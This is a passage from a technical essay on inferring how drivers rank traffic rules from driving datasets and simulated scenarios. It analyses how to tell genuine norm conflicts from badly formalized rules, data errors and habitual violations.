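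The rule could also be badly formalized. The safe-distance formula used by Esterle and colleagues applies at every moment, so it counts a violation even when a car has just merged ahead and a careful driver is already slowing down. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses a version of the same German rule that gives drivers three seconds to restore the gap after someone cuts in. Cars often cut in on a merging road, so some of the 8% in the German scene may be violations of this kind.

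The most useful evidence is again whether the driver had a fully compliant trajectory available, and the program in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair* looks for one. It takes a recording in which a car breaks a rule and estimates the latest moment at which braking, accelerating or steering could have prevented the violation. It then computes the set of positions and speeds the car could have reached from that moment on while keeping the rules and avoiding collisions. The computation overestimates this set, so an empty set means that no compliant trajectory was left. Otherwise, the program picks a trajectory from the set and checks it against the rules.

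In one recording from a German highway, a driver got too close to the car ahead and, 0.4 seconds later, broke a speed rule. The two rules didn't conflict, because the program found that the driver could have kept both by braking as late as 0.2 seconds before the first violation.

Whether a violation counts as a conflict depends on when the search starts. A car that is already 8 meters behind another can't open up a 14-meter gap instantly, so a search that starts there would count every tailgater as facing a conflict. The search has to start early enough to include the time when the driver could have stayed back.

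Even a well-timed search can't tell a conflict from a bad rule, because a driver whom someone has just cut in on may have no compliant trajectory either. Correcting the rule and checking again can separate the two. For the car on the merging road, the results would be:

| Reading | Compliant trajectory under the original rule? | Still a violation with three seconds' grace? |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | No | Yes |
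| Convenience | Yes | Yes |
| Badly formalized rule | Usually not | No |

### How many violations could be conflicts

Guo and colleagues' data include scores for 16,384 candidate paths in every scene, which allows a rough version of this search on a large scale. In 9,831 of the 9,982 scenes where the driver failed lane keeping, at least one candidate kept to the lane. These scenes could still involve a conflict, because a path that keeps to the lane might hit a parked truck.

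A stricter test rejects any path that fails the check for collisions, drivable area, driving direction or traffic lights. It rejected all 16,384 candidate paths in 1,589 scenes (1.5% of the total) where the driver had failed a check. Up to 1,448 of these scenes involve a single check that no candidate could pass, most often the traffic light. Perhaps the car was going too fast to stop, or the data had the wrong color for the light. Either way, these scenes don't show which of two norms takes priority.

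That leaves at least 141 scenes, about one in 730, in which the test rejected every candidate even though no single check rejected all of them. These scenes are the most likely to be real conflicts, although a finer search might find a compliant path in some of them. The test also ignores lane keeping, so it would miss a conflict between staying in the lane and getting past an obstacle.

Many of the other violations may come from how the checks define a rule. The lane-keeping check fails a car that stays more than half a meter from the center line of its route for two seconds outside an intersection. Among the scenes where the driver failed this check but some candidate passed, the driver stayed within a meter of the line in almost a third, which most people would not call leaving a lane. The driver strayed more than 3.5 meters, roughly the width of a lane, in only 9% of the scenes where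 the driver failed and some candidate passed. Esterle and colleagues suggest that if drivers break a rule nearly 100% of the time, the formula for the rule is probably wrong.

Bad data, like a bad rule, can make legal driving look like a violation. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (2025) describes a method for filling in missing traffic-light states and correcting wrong ones. In the original data, at least one vehicle appeared to run a red light in 15.7% of more than 360,000 scenes with traffic lights. After the corrections, the figure was 2.9%. The method infers the color of a light partly from how cars move, so it may have turned some real violations into legal driving, but much of the original 15.7% was probably error. The labels in *SinD 2.0* also depend on maps and signal data, and they have not yet been checked by hand on a large scale. The gap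 between 21% and 53% for crossing a solid line may reflect road layouts and maps more than how much drivers in each city respect the line.

### If a learner treats every violation as a choice

Suppose a driver follows another car at the same speed for ten minutes, staying one second behind it instead of three. Tailgating gets the driver there only two seconds sooner. A learner that treats this as a resolved conflict between keeping distance and avoiding delay will infer that 600 seconds of driving too close matter no more to the driver than two seconds of delay, so each second too close has at most 1/300 of the weight of a second of delay.

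A car with these weights reaches the end of a merging lane. It can stop, which delays it by ten seconds, or squeeze in and spend five seconds too close to another car. Squeezing in carries a penalty of at most 5/300, or about 0.02, and stopping carries a penalty of 10, so the car squeezes in. If the driver it learned from would have stopped, five seconds too close must weigh at least as much as ten seconds of delay, so the true weight on distance is at least 2. The learned weight is at least 600 times too low because the learner treated ten minutes of habit as a considered judgment.

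The same mistake distorts the ranking of whole sets of rules. In the German merging scene, drivers were too close 8% of the time, while only 1% of cars broke the zipper-merge rule. A learner that ranked rules by how rarely people break them would put taking turns at a merge above leaving enough room to brake. Few drivers would agree with that. The learner would also rank speed limits near the bottom, below rules that drivers seldom have reason to break.

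NAVSIM does not penalize software for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* that the labels may be wrong or the driver may have had a good reason, such as passing an obstacle. The first case corresponds to a bad rule and the second to a real conflict, but the exemption also covers violations for convenience. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it could hide important failures.

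Guo and colleagues found that a program for producing training labels from NAVSIM applies the same exemption. Whenever the human driver failed lane keeping, the program marked all 16,384 candidate paths as passing, although in the median scene 14,391 of them had failed. The paths marked as passing included some that went several meters out of the lane.

A model trained on these labels was much worse at judging lane keeping in scenes where the human had failed the check. Guo and colleagues tested how often it ranked a path that kept to the lane above one that didn't, in scenes outside its training data. It did so 71% of the time in the median scene where the human had failed, compared with 98% in similar scenes where the human had passed. The researchers then trained copies of the model a little further, some on the excused labels and some on the original ones. The original labels raised lane-keeping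 scores by 2.5 to 3.5 points in scenes where the human had broken a rule, although the model's plans became less consistent from one moment to the next.

A more careful learner could count a violation as evidence about priorities only when a search found no compliant path. Applying the stricter test to the NAVSIM scenes, it would keep 1,589 of the 12,576 in which the driver failed a check. If it also discarded scenes where a single check was impossible to pass, as few as 141 might remain.

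## Searching millions of miles for rare driving scenes

A learner that finds too few real conflicts in the NAVSIM scenes could search a much larger record. Companies that run self-driving cars already search their own large records for unusual scenes, because ordinary traffic is too easy to show where their software fails. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a public dataset of long-tail scenes this way. These are rare or difficult driving situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling in front of the car.

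### From 6.4 million miles to about 2,000

Waymo's programs label each log with the position, track and predicted motion of every object around the car, and match the log to a map. The search applies hand-written rules to these labels and uses a language model that can interpret images. It sorts scenes into eleven categories. Nine cover construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, maneuvers on multi-lane roads, maneuvers on single-lane roads, cut-ins, debris or animals, and special vehicles such as ambulances. A "spotlight" category holds hand-picked scenes with unusual objects that Google's Gemini model helped to find, and the last category holds everything else. Each category has its own criteria. For example, a scene enters the cyclist category if a rider loses control nearby or the car has to deal with a group of riders.

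Xu and colleagues tested how selective this search was on a recent batch of logs covering 6,391,012 miles. The search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. People then reviewed those miles and kept 30% of them, about 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, which comes to just over 22 hours, although Xu and colleagues give its length as about 12. Intersections, debris and pedestrians are the largest categories. In most segments the car goes straight ahead, counting those where it brakes hard or swerves. In 10.3% it changes lanes, usually to avoid a collision or an obstacle.

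The supply of recorded driving is no longer the main obstacle. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 6.4 million miles is about 320,000 hours of driving. If one conflict occurs every 100 hours, that is 16 times the 19,800 hours a learner would need to see a conflict between every pair of ten norms. A pair that conflicts only once in a million hours would probably still be missing. But nobody can watch that much driving, so the conflicts have to be found automatically, and Waymo was searching for something else.

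### Three trajectories and a score

Waymo also had people rate different ways of handling each scene. The raters watched the whole segment and decided what the car should do. They then picked the critical moment, the earliest frame in which the cameras show the event that calls for a decision. They were also told to choose a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. That may be too late for a search for conflicts, because a car that has begun to swerve may no longer be able to keep every rule.

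A program that predicts how vehicles move then generates up to 64 trajectories from the critical moment, each five seconds long. Another program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and keeps a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. The raters choose three of these. At least one must be a good way to handle the scene, and the others should show different behavior, which may be worse.

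Every trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points each for a safety fault, breaking the law and reacting late, and one point each for needless braking and inefficient driving. A trajectory needs at least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

These deductions are weights, and Xu and colleagues chose them before anyone rated a scene. Suppose a truck blocks the lane and no legal exception allows the car to cross the solid line. A trajectory that crosses the line safely loses two points and scores 8. One that stays within the law but passes dangerously close to a cyclist also scores 8. One that waits behind the truck loses a point for inefficiency and scores 9. A rater who thinks endangering a cyclist is a hundred times worse than crossing a line will still give the first two trajectories the same score. Anyone who tried to infer the raters' priorities from such scores would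 mostly recover the weights in the scoring guide.

The raters do get to decide what counts as a fault, and if a trajectory has several faults, they may deduct extra points for how serious the combination is. One deduction under each of the five headings adds up to 8, so a score of 0 or 1 requires either extra deductions or repeated faults. The extra deductions could reveal something about a rater's own priorities, but the score is a single number, and a 5 could come from many combinations of faults and extra deductions.

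The same weights can also end up in driving software. Xu and colleagues grade a program by how close its planned path comes to a rated trajectory and how highly that trajectory was rated. Poutine, the best of the programs they describe, was trained with this grade as its reward. No path gets less than 4, so the grade does not distinguish a trajectory rated 1 from one rated 4, even though the worst violations should be among the trajectories with those low ratings.

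### The scenes that nuReasoning keeps

*nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset from UCLA and the self-driving company Motional, is five times as large. The researchers took logs that Motional's engineers had already filtered and cut them into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, using one front-camera image per second. Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail scenes. The dataset contains 20,000 clips of 20 seconds, each centered on the moment when the vehicle had to decide what to do.

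Huang and colleagues kept a scene only if something unusual clearly changed the vehicle's behavior, for example by making it brake, yield or change lanes. This is sensible for a dataset about decisions, but it would distort what a learner infers about priorities. Suppose a squirrel runs into the road while another car is following closely. One driver brakes hard and risks being hit from behind, while another resolves the same conflict the opposite way and drives over the squirrel. The search keeps the first clip but tends to discard the second, because that vehicle's behavior never changed. A learner would therefore see drivers brake for squirrels almost every time.

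Under the scoring instructions, a clip can receive a 9 or 10 for "severe rule conflict", an imminent risk of collision or a highly unusual hazard. Only 0.4% of the clips, about 80, scored that high. The instructions don't define a rule conflict or give it a separate label, so the dataset doesn't show how many of the 80 contain one. A driver who calmly crosses a solid line to get around a truck would probably get a 5 or 6.

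Each clip also comes with an explanation of what the vehicle did, which a language model drafts and experts check. The model's instructions set out a fixed order of reasons: avoiding collisions, obeying regulations, road geometry and comfort, and then efficiency. The model must also treat the recorded trajectory as correct and, if the images seem to conflict with it, interpret the scene so that the trajectory makes sense. If a driver runs a red light out of impatience, a model that follows these instructions has to find a legitimate reason or decide that the light was not red. Experts can correct such mistakes, and Huang and colleagues state that the explanations don't recover a driver's actual reasons.

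The dataset also rates actions that the vehicle could have taken instead. An alternative is "unsafe" if it risks a collision, breaks a traffic rule, runs into a blocked path or leaves the drivable area. Crossing a solid line on an empty road and driving into a cyclist can therefore have the same label. In a real dilemma every option would break some rule, so the label alone could not show which was least bad. Annotators do rank the most dangerous alternatives by risk, but they use the same fixed order of reasons. They also remove cases that remain ambiguous after review, and real dilemmas are probably overrepresented among them.

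### Difficult scenes and dilemmas

Neither project set out to find rule conflicts. Waymo's 0.03% measures how common difficult scenes are, and many of those involve no conflict. But a driver who waits behind a delivery truck on a quiet street may be choosing between two rules, even though the scene is common and easy. The rate of conflicts could therefore be higher or lower than 0.03%. A few of Waymo's criteria, such as overtaking on a narrow single-lane road or going around vehicles that block the lane, would probably turn up more conflicts than the rest.

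Another complication is that the segments come from a mixture of manual and autonomous driving, according to Xu and colleagues. When Waymo's software crosses a line to get around an obstacle, it does so because of how engineers designed and trained it. A learner that treats the segment as a human demonstration will learn Waymo's priorities, and perhaps some of the software's bugs. This may be fine for someone who wants to copy Waymo's cars, but anyone who wants to know how people rank the rules would have to identify the autonomous segments and set them aside.

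### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why adding more ordinary driving helps so little. For each recorded scene, training computes a small change to a neural network's settings that would improve its performance on that scene, then applies the average of these changes over many scenes. Liu and Feng assume that the changes from normal scenes average out to zero, so these scenes add only random noise. The network is moved in a consistent direction only by critical scenes, such as crashes and near misses.

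Let ρ be the proportion of scenes that are critical, and suppose that the changes are equally large, on average, in both kinds of scene. If the learner counts every normal scene as zero, it gets the same average with much less noise:

variance using critical scenes only ≤ ρ × variance using all scenes

If ρ were 0.0003, roughly Waymo's share of difficult miles, a learner that used all the data would need more than 3,000 times as much driving to estimate the average as precisely. Liu and Feng mention values of ρ as low as one in a million.

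Norm conflicts are the critical scenes for learning priorities. The 1,000 invented drives on the empty street gave the learner no information, and they added no noise because that driver never made a mistake. Real drivers drift over lines and misjudge deadlines, so a learner that treats these mistakes as evidence picks up a little noise from every ordinary mile. It would do better to find the conflicts first and learn only from those.

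Liu and Feng point out that the hard part is deciding which scenes are critical. Near misses matter as well as crashes, because they show what a car did right. But the part of a crash recording before anyone does anything dangerous may be uninformative. Norm conflicts are also hard to identify, because a search that looks only for trouble will miss a driver who resolves a conflict so smoothly that nothing seems to happen.

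### A search aimed at conflicts

A more direct search would apply the definition of a norm conflict to every scene in the log:

1. Pick a moment early enough that the driver still had a free choice.
2. Generate a large set of trajectories that the car could physically have followed from there.
3. Give each trajectory a violation score on every rule.
4. Flag the scene if no trajectory scores zero on all of them.
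5. Drop any rule that every trajectory breaks, and repeat the test with the rest. If some trajectory now complies, the scene usually shows nothing about priorities.

Call the set of trajectories T, and let v₁(τ) to vₙ(τ) be the violation scores of trajectory τ on n rules. The search flags a scene when

min over τ in T of (v₁(τ) + v₂(τ) + … + vₙ(τ)) > 0.

Using the sum here requires no assumption about weights, because violation scores are never negative and the sum is zero only if every rule is kept. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of legal rules in automated driving, uses the term "necessary violation" when discussing cases where no entirely lawful action exists.

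For the street with the truck, suppose that the car has a deadline that will pass before the truck leaves. A simple set of trajectories might score as follows, with 1 for a violation:

| Trajectory | Collision | Line | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Let the cyclist pass, then cross | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cross at once | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row contains a 1, so the search flags the scene, and no column consists only of 1s, so the last step keeps the flag. Crossing at once is no better than letting the cyclist pass first on any rule, and it is worse on one. That leaves two sensible options, which differ on the line and deadline rules, so the driver's choice between them is evidence about how the driver ranks those two rules. If the driver crossed at once, that looks more like a mistake than a sign of the driver's priorities.

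### Work that comes close

Several projects carry out some of these steps for other purposes. *RuleFuser* (2024) scores candidate trajectories against seven ranked rules, from avoiding collisions down to staying aligned with the route, and uses the scores to guide a planner. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) screens 256 high-scoring candidates for each of 103,263 NAVSIM scenes and uses those that pass as training targets. In scenes where none passes, the method still learns from the human driver's path and from the scores. Those scenes would be a natural place to start looking for conflicts.

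*Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a program that first looks for a trajectory that follows every rule. If there is none, the program relaxes the lowest-priority rules and tries again, moving up the ranking until it finds a trajectory that follows the remaining rules. The first failure is enough to detect a conflict, and it doesn't depend on the ranking. The later steps do depend on it, so a learner trying to discover the ranking would also have to relax the rules in other orders.

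Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea on real traffic scenes in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. They built a controller that replans ten times a second and records which rules it had to relax, then ran it in simulation on 150 scenes from Waymo's motion dataset. It relaxed the rule about keeping to the route on about 17% of steps, the road-edge rule on 4.9%, the collision rule on 2.5% and the speed limit on 1.6%.

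These figures do not measure how often conflicts occur. The controller's penalty grows with the square of a violation, so small violations add almost nothing to it, and the controller may commit one even where it could have complied. Its route rule measures the distance from the recorded path, which has little to do with traffic law. The controller also plans its own path, so it may run into a conflict that the original driver avoided, or avoid one that the driver faced.

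The largest search of this kind starts from rule violations. Bogdoll and colleagues had suggested finding interesting scenes by measuring how closely drivers follow the rules. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach in *DriveJudge*, using a public collection of more than 300,000 clips of 20 seconds. They scored the human driving with automatic checks similar to NAVSIM's, selected segments with low scores, and asked people whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. People labeled 10,732 segments, which they then divided into 33,577 two-second windows. Only 15.3% of the windows counted as failures.

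The rule scores alone predicted these judgments poorly. They ranked a reasonable window from the test set above an unreasonable one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that first selects the rules relevant to the scene did so 79% of the time.

The reasonable low-scoring windows are probably a good place to find real conflicts, but Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the driver could have kept every rule. Some of the windows may show harmless tailgating or badly formalized rules. Their method also discards information about priorities. If people approve of driving that scores badly on a rule, the model learns to treat that rule as irrelevant in the scene. In one example, a car moves into the opposite lane to avoid a construction zone, and the model gives it a perfect score. But the lane rule still matters there, even though it has lower priority. A driver who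 goes three meters into the opposite lane when one meter would do has broken the rule more than necessary, and a score that ignores lane keeping would be the same in both cases.

### How the search can go wrong

The search wrongly flags a scene when compliant trajectories exist but it finds none of them. Suppose each trajectory a program generates has a 1% chance of keeping every rule. If the program draws 64 independently, the most that Waymo's generates, it will miss all the compliant ones 53% of the time. With 16,384 candidates, the number Guo and colleagues had for each NAVSIM scene, the chance of missing them all is negligible. But more candidates don't help if the program never generates the right kind of trajectory. Waymo's trajectories last five seconds and NAVSIM's last four. If a car has to wait ten seconds for a cyclist and then cross, it will look stuck in any trajectory that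 short.

Methods that compute everywhere the car could go make the opposite error and can miss a conflict. *SanDRA* (2025), a decision-making method for automated vehicles, overestimates the set of states that a car can reach while keeping the rules, as does the program in *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair*. The set may therefore include states that the car can't really reach, which can hide a conflict. The two approaches work well together because a sampled trajectory that keeps every rule shows that there is no conflict and an empty set shows that there is one, so people only need to look at scenes where neither is found.

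Both approaches still depend on what other road users would have done. Waymo's raters compare each trajectory with the recorded movements of everyone else, who can't react to it. If the car had braked for a pedestrian, the driver behind would probably have braked too. But the recorded driver keeps going and would hit the braking car, so the scene looks like a dilemma.

Perception errors can create conflicts as well. A misplaced lane line or a traffic light recorded in the wrong color can make every trajectory look like a violation. These errors are likely to be worst in rare scenes. Xu and colleagues note that automatic collision scores require the positions and movements of everything nearby, which are hard to obtain for a flock of birds.

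The thresholds in the rules matter just as much. Suppose a parked car sticks out 0.7 meters into a 3-meter lane, and a car 2 meters wide is trying to pass. If the clearance rule requires 0.5 meters, the passing car needs 3.2 meters and has to leave its lane. If the rule requires only 0.2 meters, the car needs 2.9 meters and there is no conflict. Hajieghrary and colleagues' following-distance rule is an extreme case. At 15 meters per second, it applies to any tracked vehicle within 22.5 meters in any direction, so a car in the next lane can count as being too close ahead. One remedy is to run the search with several reasonable thresholds and trust only the scenes that every version flags.

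Data cleaning can also remove conflicts before the search begins. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes removing scenes in which the human driver scores below 0.8, on the grounds that such scores indicate annotation errors. But a low score can also mean that the driver had to break a rule, so anyone looking for conflicts would want the removed scenes. Guo and colleagues found 34 training scenes below 0.8 even under the most lenient scoring method, so the filter can't have worked exactly as described.

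Even a low error rate is a problem when conflicts are rare. If one scene in 10,000 contains a conflict and the search wrongly flags 1% of the others, a million scenes will yield 100 real conflicts and about 10,000 false ones. Searching in two stages could reduce the work. In *AgenticConflictLens*, Khalili, Moshfeghi and colleagues (2026) do this to find near misses, which they call conflicts, in 96 hours of traffic-camera video. A quick scan picks out promising intervals, and a slower check examines only those, which make up 8.7% of the video from one city and 11.9% from the other. They acknowledge that the quick scan can miss events if its filters are too strict, and that it returns many weak candidates in dense traffic.

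nuReasoning would be a practical place to try a search for rule conflicts, since its clips come with labeled objects, maps and the states of traffic lights. According to Huang and colleagues, WOD-E2E has no object or map labels, so outsiders would have to add them first. If conflicts were as common in nuReasoning as the lowest estimate for NAVSIM suggests, about one scene in 730, its 20,000 clips would contain 27. There should be more, because the clips were selected for difficulty, but most would probably involve the same few pairs of rules, such as keeping to the lane and getting past an obstacle.

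## Building traffic scenes in which rules collide

Researchers who can't find enough conflicts in recorded driving can build them in a simulator. In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues did this at Motional, the company that later supplied the logs for nuReasoning. They created 92 traffic scenarios, chosen to bring out trade-offs between driving rules, and 576 ways of driving through them. They asked people which ways were more reasonable.

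### 92 scenarios and 40,560 judgments

Helou and colleagues built some scenarios by hand and picked the others from many candidates produced by a traffic simulator. Every scenario takes place in sunny weather on one of two maps, a town with four-way intersections or a small suburb. Within a scenario, only one car's path changes, and the other road users repeat the same movements each time.

The judges were 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had to have more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass a test on easy examples. For each judgment, a worker watched two videos of the same scenario and picked the one with the more reasonable driving. The workers made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs of drives, or about 24 per pair. If each judgment took half a minute, the work took about 340 hours, far less than the 19,800 hours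 of driving that a learner might need to observe a conflict between every pair of ten norms.

Helou and colleagues measured how far the judges agreed about a pair by dividing the difference between the two vote counts by their total:

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

A vote of 10 to 4 gives 0.43. The figure was above 0.8 in 763 pairs (45%), meaning more than nine in ten judges chose the same drive. It was 0.2 or less in 180 pairs (11%), a split of 60 to 40 or closer.

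Each drive also has a violation score on 14 rules. The average drive broke four of them, and only about 4% of drives broke none. The judges therefore saw far more violations than a learner would find in ordinary logs. In the NAVSIM recordings, human drivers failed at least one check in 12.2% of scenes. The two datasets use different rules, though, and Motional's lane rule counts every crossing of a lane boundary, even a legal lane change. Helou and colleagues don't report how often ordinary driving breaks the same 14 rules. They wanted imperfect drives, and they warn that the dataset doesn't represent how a safe self-driving car behaves.

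### What a choice between two drives reveals

A pair of drives can include many rule violations and still give no evidence about priorities. If one drive is worse on every rule where the two differ, anyone should prefer the other, whatever their priorities. The pair presents a trade-off only if each drive is worse than the other on at least one rule. Helou and colleagues don't report how many pairs meet this condition, and some of the 763 near-unanimous pairs may not.

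When there is a trade-off, the choice limits what the weights can be. Let v(A) and v(B) be the lists of violation scores for two drives, and w the list of weights. Someone who adds up weighted penalties prefers A if

w · (v(B) − v(A)) > 0,

where the dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the results added. Suppose A scores 2 on the lane rule and 0 on clearance, while B scores 0 and 3. A person who prefers A must give a unit of clearance at least two thirds of the weight of a unit of lane violation. Logistic regression, one of the methods that Helou and colleagues tried, turns the same sum into a probability:

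P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w · (v(B) − v(A))))

It then looks for the weights that make the crowd's choices most probable.

One pair in the dataset shows the car hitting another vehicle in one video and a pedestrian in the other. Of 34 judges, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. A rulebook that Motional's experts wrote without seeing the data also ranks that collision as better, because it puts avoiding pedestrians above everything else. But logistic regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Overall, logistic regression matched the crowd on 79.1% of pairs and the random forest on 82.3%, compared with 78.4% for the rulebook (with a decision tree to settle the pairs it couldn't rank). A learner can evidently predict most of people's choices and still get a very important priority backwards.

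In another pair, one drive passes very close to a vehicle on its right, and the other strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 judges preferred the second drive, but the rulebook ranked the first higher because it puts staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, however small the violation. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold that a program could learn from data. This would work much like Halder and colleagues' coarse steps.

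### Scenes written as programs

The ScenicRules benchmark builds its scenes with Scenic, a programming language for describing them. A Scenic program specifies a map, places road users in relation to one another and gives each a behavior. Some values can be given as ranges. In one example from Chang and colleagues, a car approaches an intersection at 6 to 11 meters per second. An oncoming car turns right, another car crosses from the side, and a pedestrian crosses the street at 1 to 3 meters per second. Each run draws new values from the ranges, so one short program can produce many similar scenes.

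With up to three other road users, there are more than a million combinations of maneuvers and positions. Chang and colleagues chose 200 common scenes from two smaller sets, one with two other cars and one with two other cars and a pedestrian. They wrote each scene as a list, such as "turning right; a car ahead, going straight; a car in the faster lane, turning left", and measured the distance between two scenes by counting the entries that differ. Their program repeatedly adds the scene that is farthest from its nearest neighbor among those already chosen. Every scene left out differs from some chosen scene in at most two entries. The number of common scenes has since grown to 300, according to the online documentation, ScenicRules' *Scenarios*.

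This procedure ensures varied maneuvers but not varied rule conflicts. Replacing a car ahead that goes straight with an oncoming car that turns left changes only two entries, but it can make an easy scene dangerous.

The 27 near-accident scenes are based on Californian collision reports, all involving self-driving cars. Chang and colleagues summarized each report in a paragraph and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with a guide to Scenic and a few worked examples. The model wrote a program in about 30 seconds. People usually needed to make only minor corrections, mainly to complicated positions and behaviors.

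The reconstructions lose some details that matter for conflicts. The instructions require the model to use the same simulated town every time, so the reconstructed crash happens on a different street. The width of the real lane, or whether its line was solid, may have determined whether the driver could lawfully avoid the crash. Collision reports also leave out conflicts that drivers resolve well. In the paper's first opening example, a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car in Austin, and the car swerved and missed the rider, so there was no collision to report.

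A scene program could show when that incident contains a conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car is traveling at 12 meters per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 6 meters per second squared. It needs

12 × 0.2 + 12² / (2 × 6) = 14.4 meters

to stop. If the rider falls 20 meters ahead, the car can brake in its lane and keep both rules. If the rider falls 10 meters ahead, the car has to leave its lane or hit the rider. At very short distances it will hit the rider whatever it does, and the scene no longer says anything about priorities. If the program draws the distance evenly from between 5 and 25 meters, the car will be unable to stop in time in 47% of runs.

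The second opening example, in which a Tesla enters the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, is harder to write as a conflict. The benchmark's comfort rules penalize acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes. Steering around the puddle produces sideways acceleration, so unless the simulator also models the jolt of hitting the water, driving straight through may violate these rules less. The comfort scores are also zero only if the car never speeds up, slows down or turns. If any nonzero score counted as a violation, comfort would conflict with progress on almost every trip, so a search for conflicts would need to set a tolerable level of discomfort.

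Running such scenes takes little computing time. Chang and colleagues tested two driving programs on the paper's 227 scenes, running each program 30 times per scene at about 20 seconds per run. The 13,620 runs would take a little over three days if they ran one at a time.

### A separate ordering for each scenario

Chang and colleagues used the Reasonable Crowd judgments to test their own ranking. They put safety-critical rules first, then rules about keeping to the proper part of the road, safety margins, predictability to other road users, and precautions against future risks. They left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data. This single ranking agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, although they had not fitted it to the judgments. Adjusting the rules' thresholds, such as the distance that counts as too close, raised agreement to 81.8%.

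Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 92 scenarios its own ordering. Safety-critical rules stayed first, which left 24 ways to arrange the other four groups. For each scenario, an algorithm tried swapping groups, kept the swap that most improved agreement with the crowd, and repeated until no swap helped. Agreement rose to 85.08% when only neighboring groups could be swapped and to 85.97% when any two could. They conclude that people's priorities depend on the context.

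For comparison, the median judge agreed with the crowd's overall preference on 84.1% of pairs, so the tuned orderings seem to represent the crowd slightly better than its typical member does. But the algorithm chose each ordering for its agreement with the same judgments later used to score it. Chang and colleagues split the data when they adjusted the thresholds, but they report no test of the tuned orderings on held-out judgments. ScenicRules' documentation page *Evaluation against Human Preferences* mentions a training split for this kind of tuning but gives no results for the remaining judgments.

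This matters because the gain is small. Going from 81% to 86% means getting about 84 more pairs right, which is less than one per scenario. Suppose that in every scenario the standard ordering and one rival disagree on four pairs, and that each is equally likely to match the crowd on any of the four. The standard ordering will get two right on average, while the better of the two orderings, picked after the fact, will average 2.75. Over 92 scenarios that adds 69 pairs, or 4.1 percentage points, even though context has no effect. The real algorithm chose from 24 orderings rather than two, so the reported gain could be mostly luck.

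Orderings tuned to individual scenarios would be hard to test properly. Helou and colleagues tested their models on whole scenarios left out of training, but that test wouldn't work here because nothing determines which ordering a new scenario should get. Researchers could instead hold back some pairs of drives from each scenario, but the same drives appear in many pairs. If the crowd prefers A to B and B to C, its choice between A and C adds little new evidence. It would be fairer to hold back every pair that includes a particular drive. A car would also need a way to tell from the features of a new scene which ordering to use.

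Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, which is partly right. In the 2021 study, the random forest matched the crowd on 61% of the pairs that divided the judges most evenly and on 93% of those where they nearly all agreed. But the experts' rulebook, even with the decision tree's help, was wrong on 13% (about 100) of the pairs where the judges nearly all agreed, and differences between people can't explain these errors.

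### Pedestrians who walk up to the car

Chang and colleagues describe one scenario in which the tuned ordering makes sense. Several pedestrians come close to the car. The standard ordering favors changing lanes to leave them more room, because it ranks safety margins above predictability. Most judges wanted the car to hold its course, so the tuned ordering puts predictability first.

Chang and colleagues also suggest that responsibility may matter, since the pedestrians closed the gap. Helou and colleagues had found a similar preference but explained it differently. In one of their pairs of drives, the car either changes lanes to keep its distance from pedestrians who are off the road or stays in its lane. All 14 judges preferred the drive in which it stayed, and Helou and colleagues concluded that the rule may demand too much distance.

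All three explanations predict that people will want the car to hold its course in the original scenario. Two further scenes could tell them apart:

| Explanation | Pedestrians stand still, just as close to the car's path | Pedestrians walk up much closer |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability outranks clearance | Hold course | Hold course |
| The required distance is too large | Hold course | Change lanes |
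| The pedestrians are responsible for the gap | Change lanes | Hold course |

A scene program could produce both by changing where the pedestrians start and how they move. Only the first explanation is a difference in priorities. In the other two, the clearance rule itself needs correcting, but an algorithm that can only reorder the rules will output a change of priority in all three cases.

### What the simulator leaves out

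The 2021 scenarios contain no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so they can't show how people rank stopping at a red light against anything else. Without bicycles, it is also impossible to build the street with the parked truck and the oncoming cyclist.

Helou and colleagues also say that comfort and speed are hard to judge from a simulation, and that the videos don't always make clear whether a collision occurred. Some of the five judges who preferred the drive that hit the pedestrian may not have seen the collision. The judges do seem to have noticed large differences in speed. In one pair, the slower car scored worse on the rule about keeping clear of pedestrians in the road, but 33 of 34 judges preferred it to the much faster one.

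The other road users follow fixed paths, so a pedestrian walking toward the car won't stop for it. Judges may prefer a car that holds its course because they expect a real pedestrian to stop. The fixed paths also make yielding difficult to represent. A car breaks Motional's yielding rule if its failure to yield forces another driver off course, but no other driver in these scenarios responds to the car.

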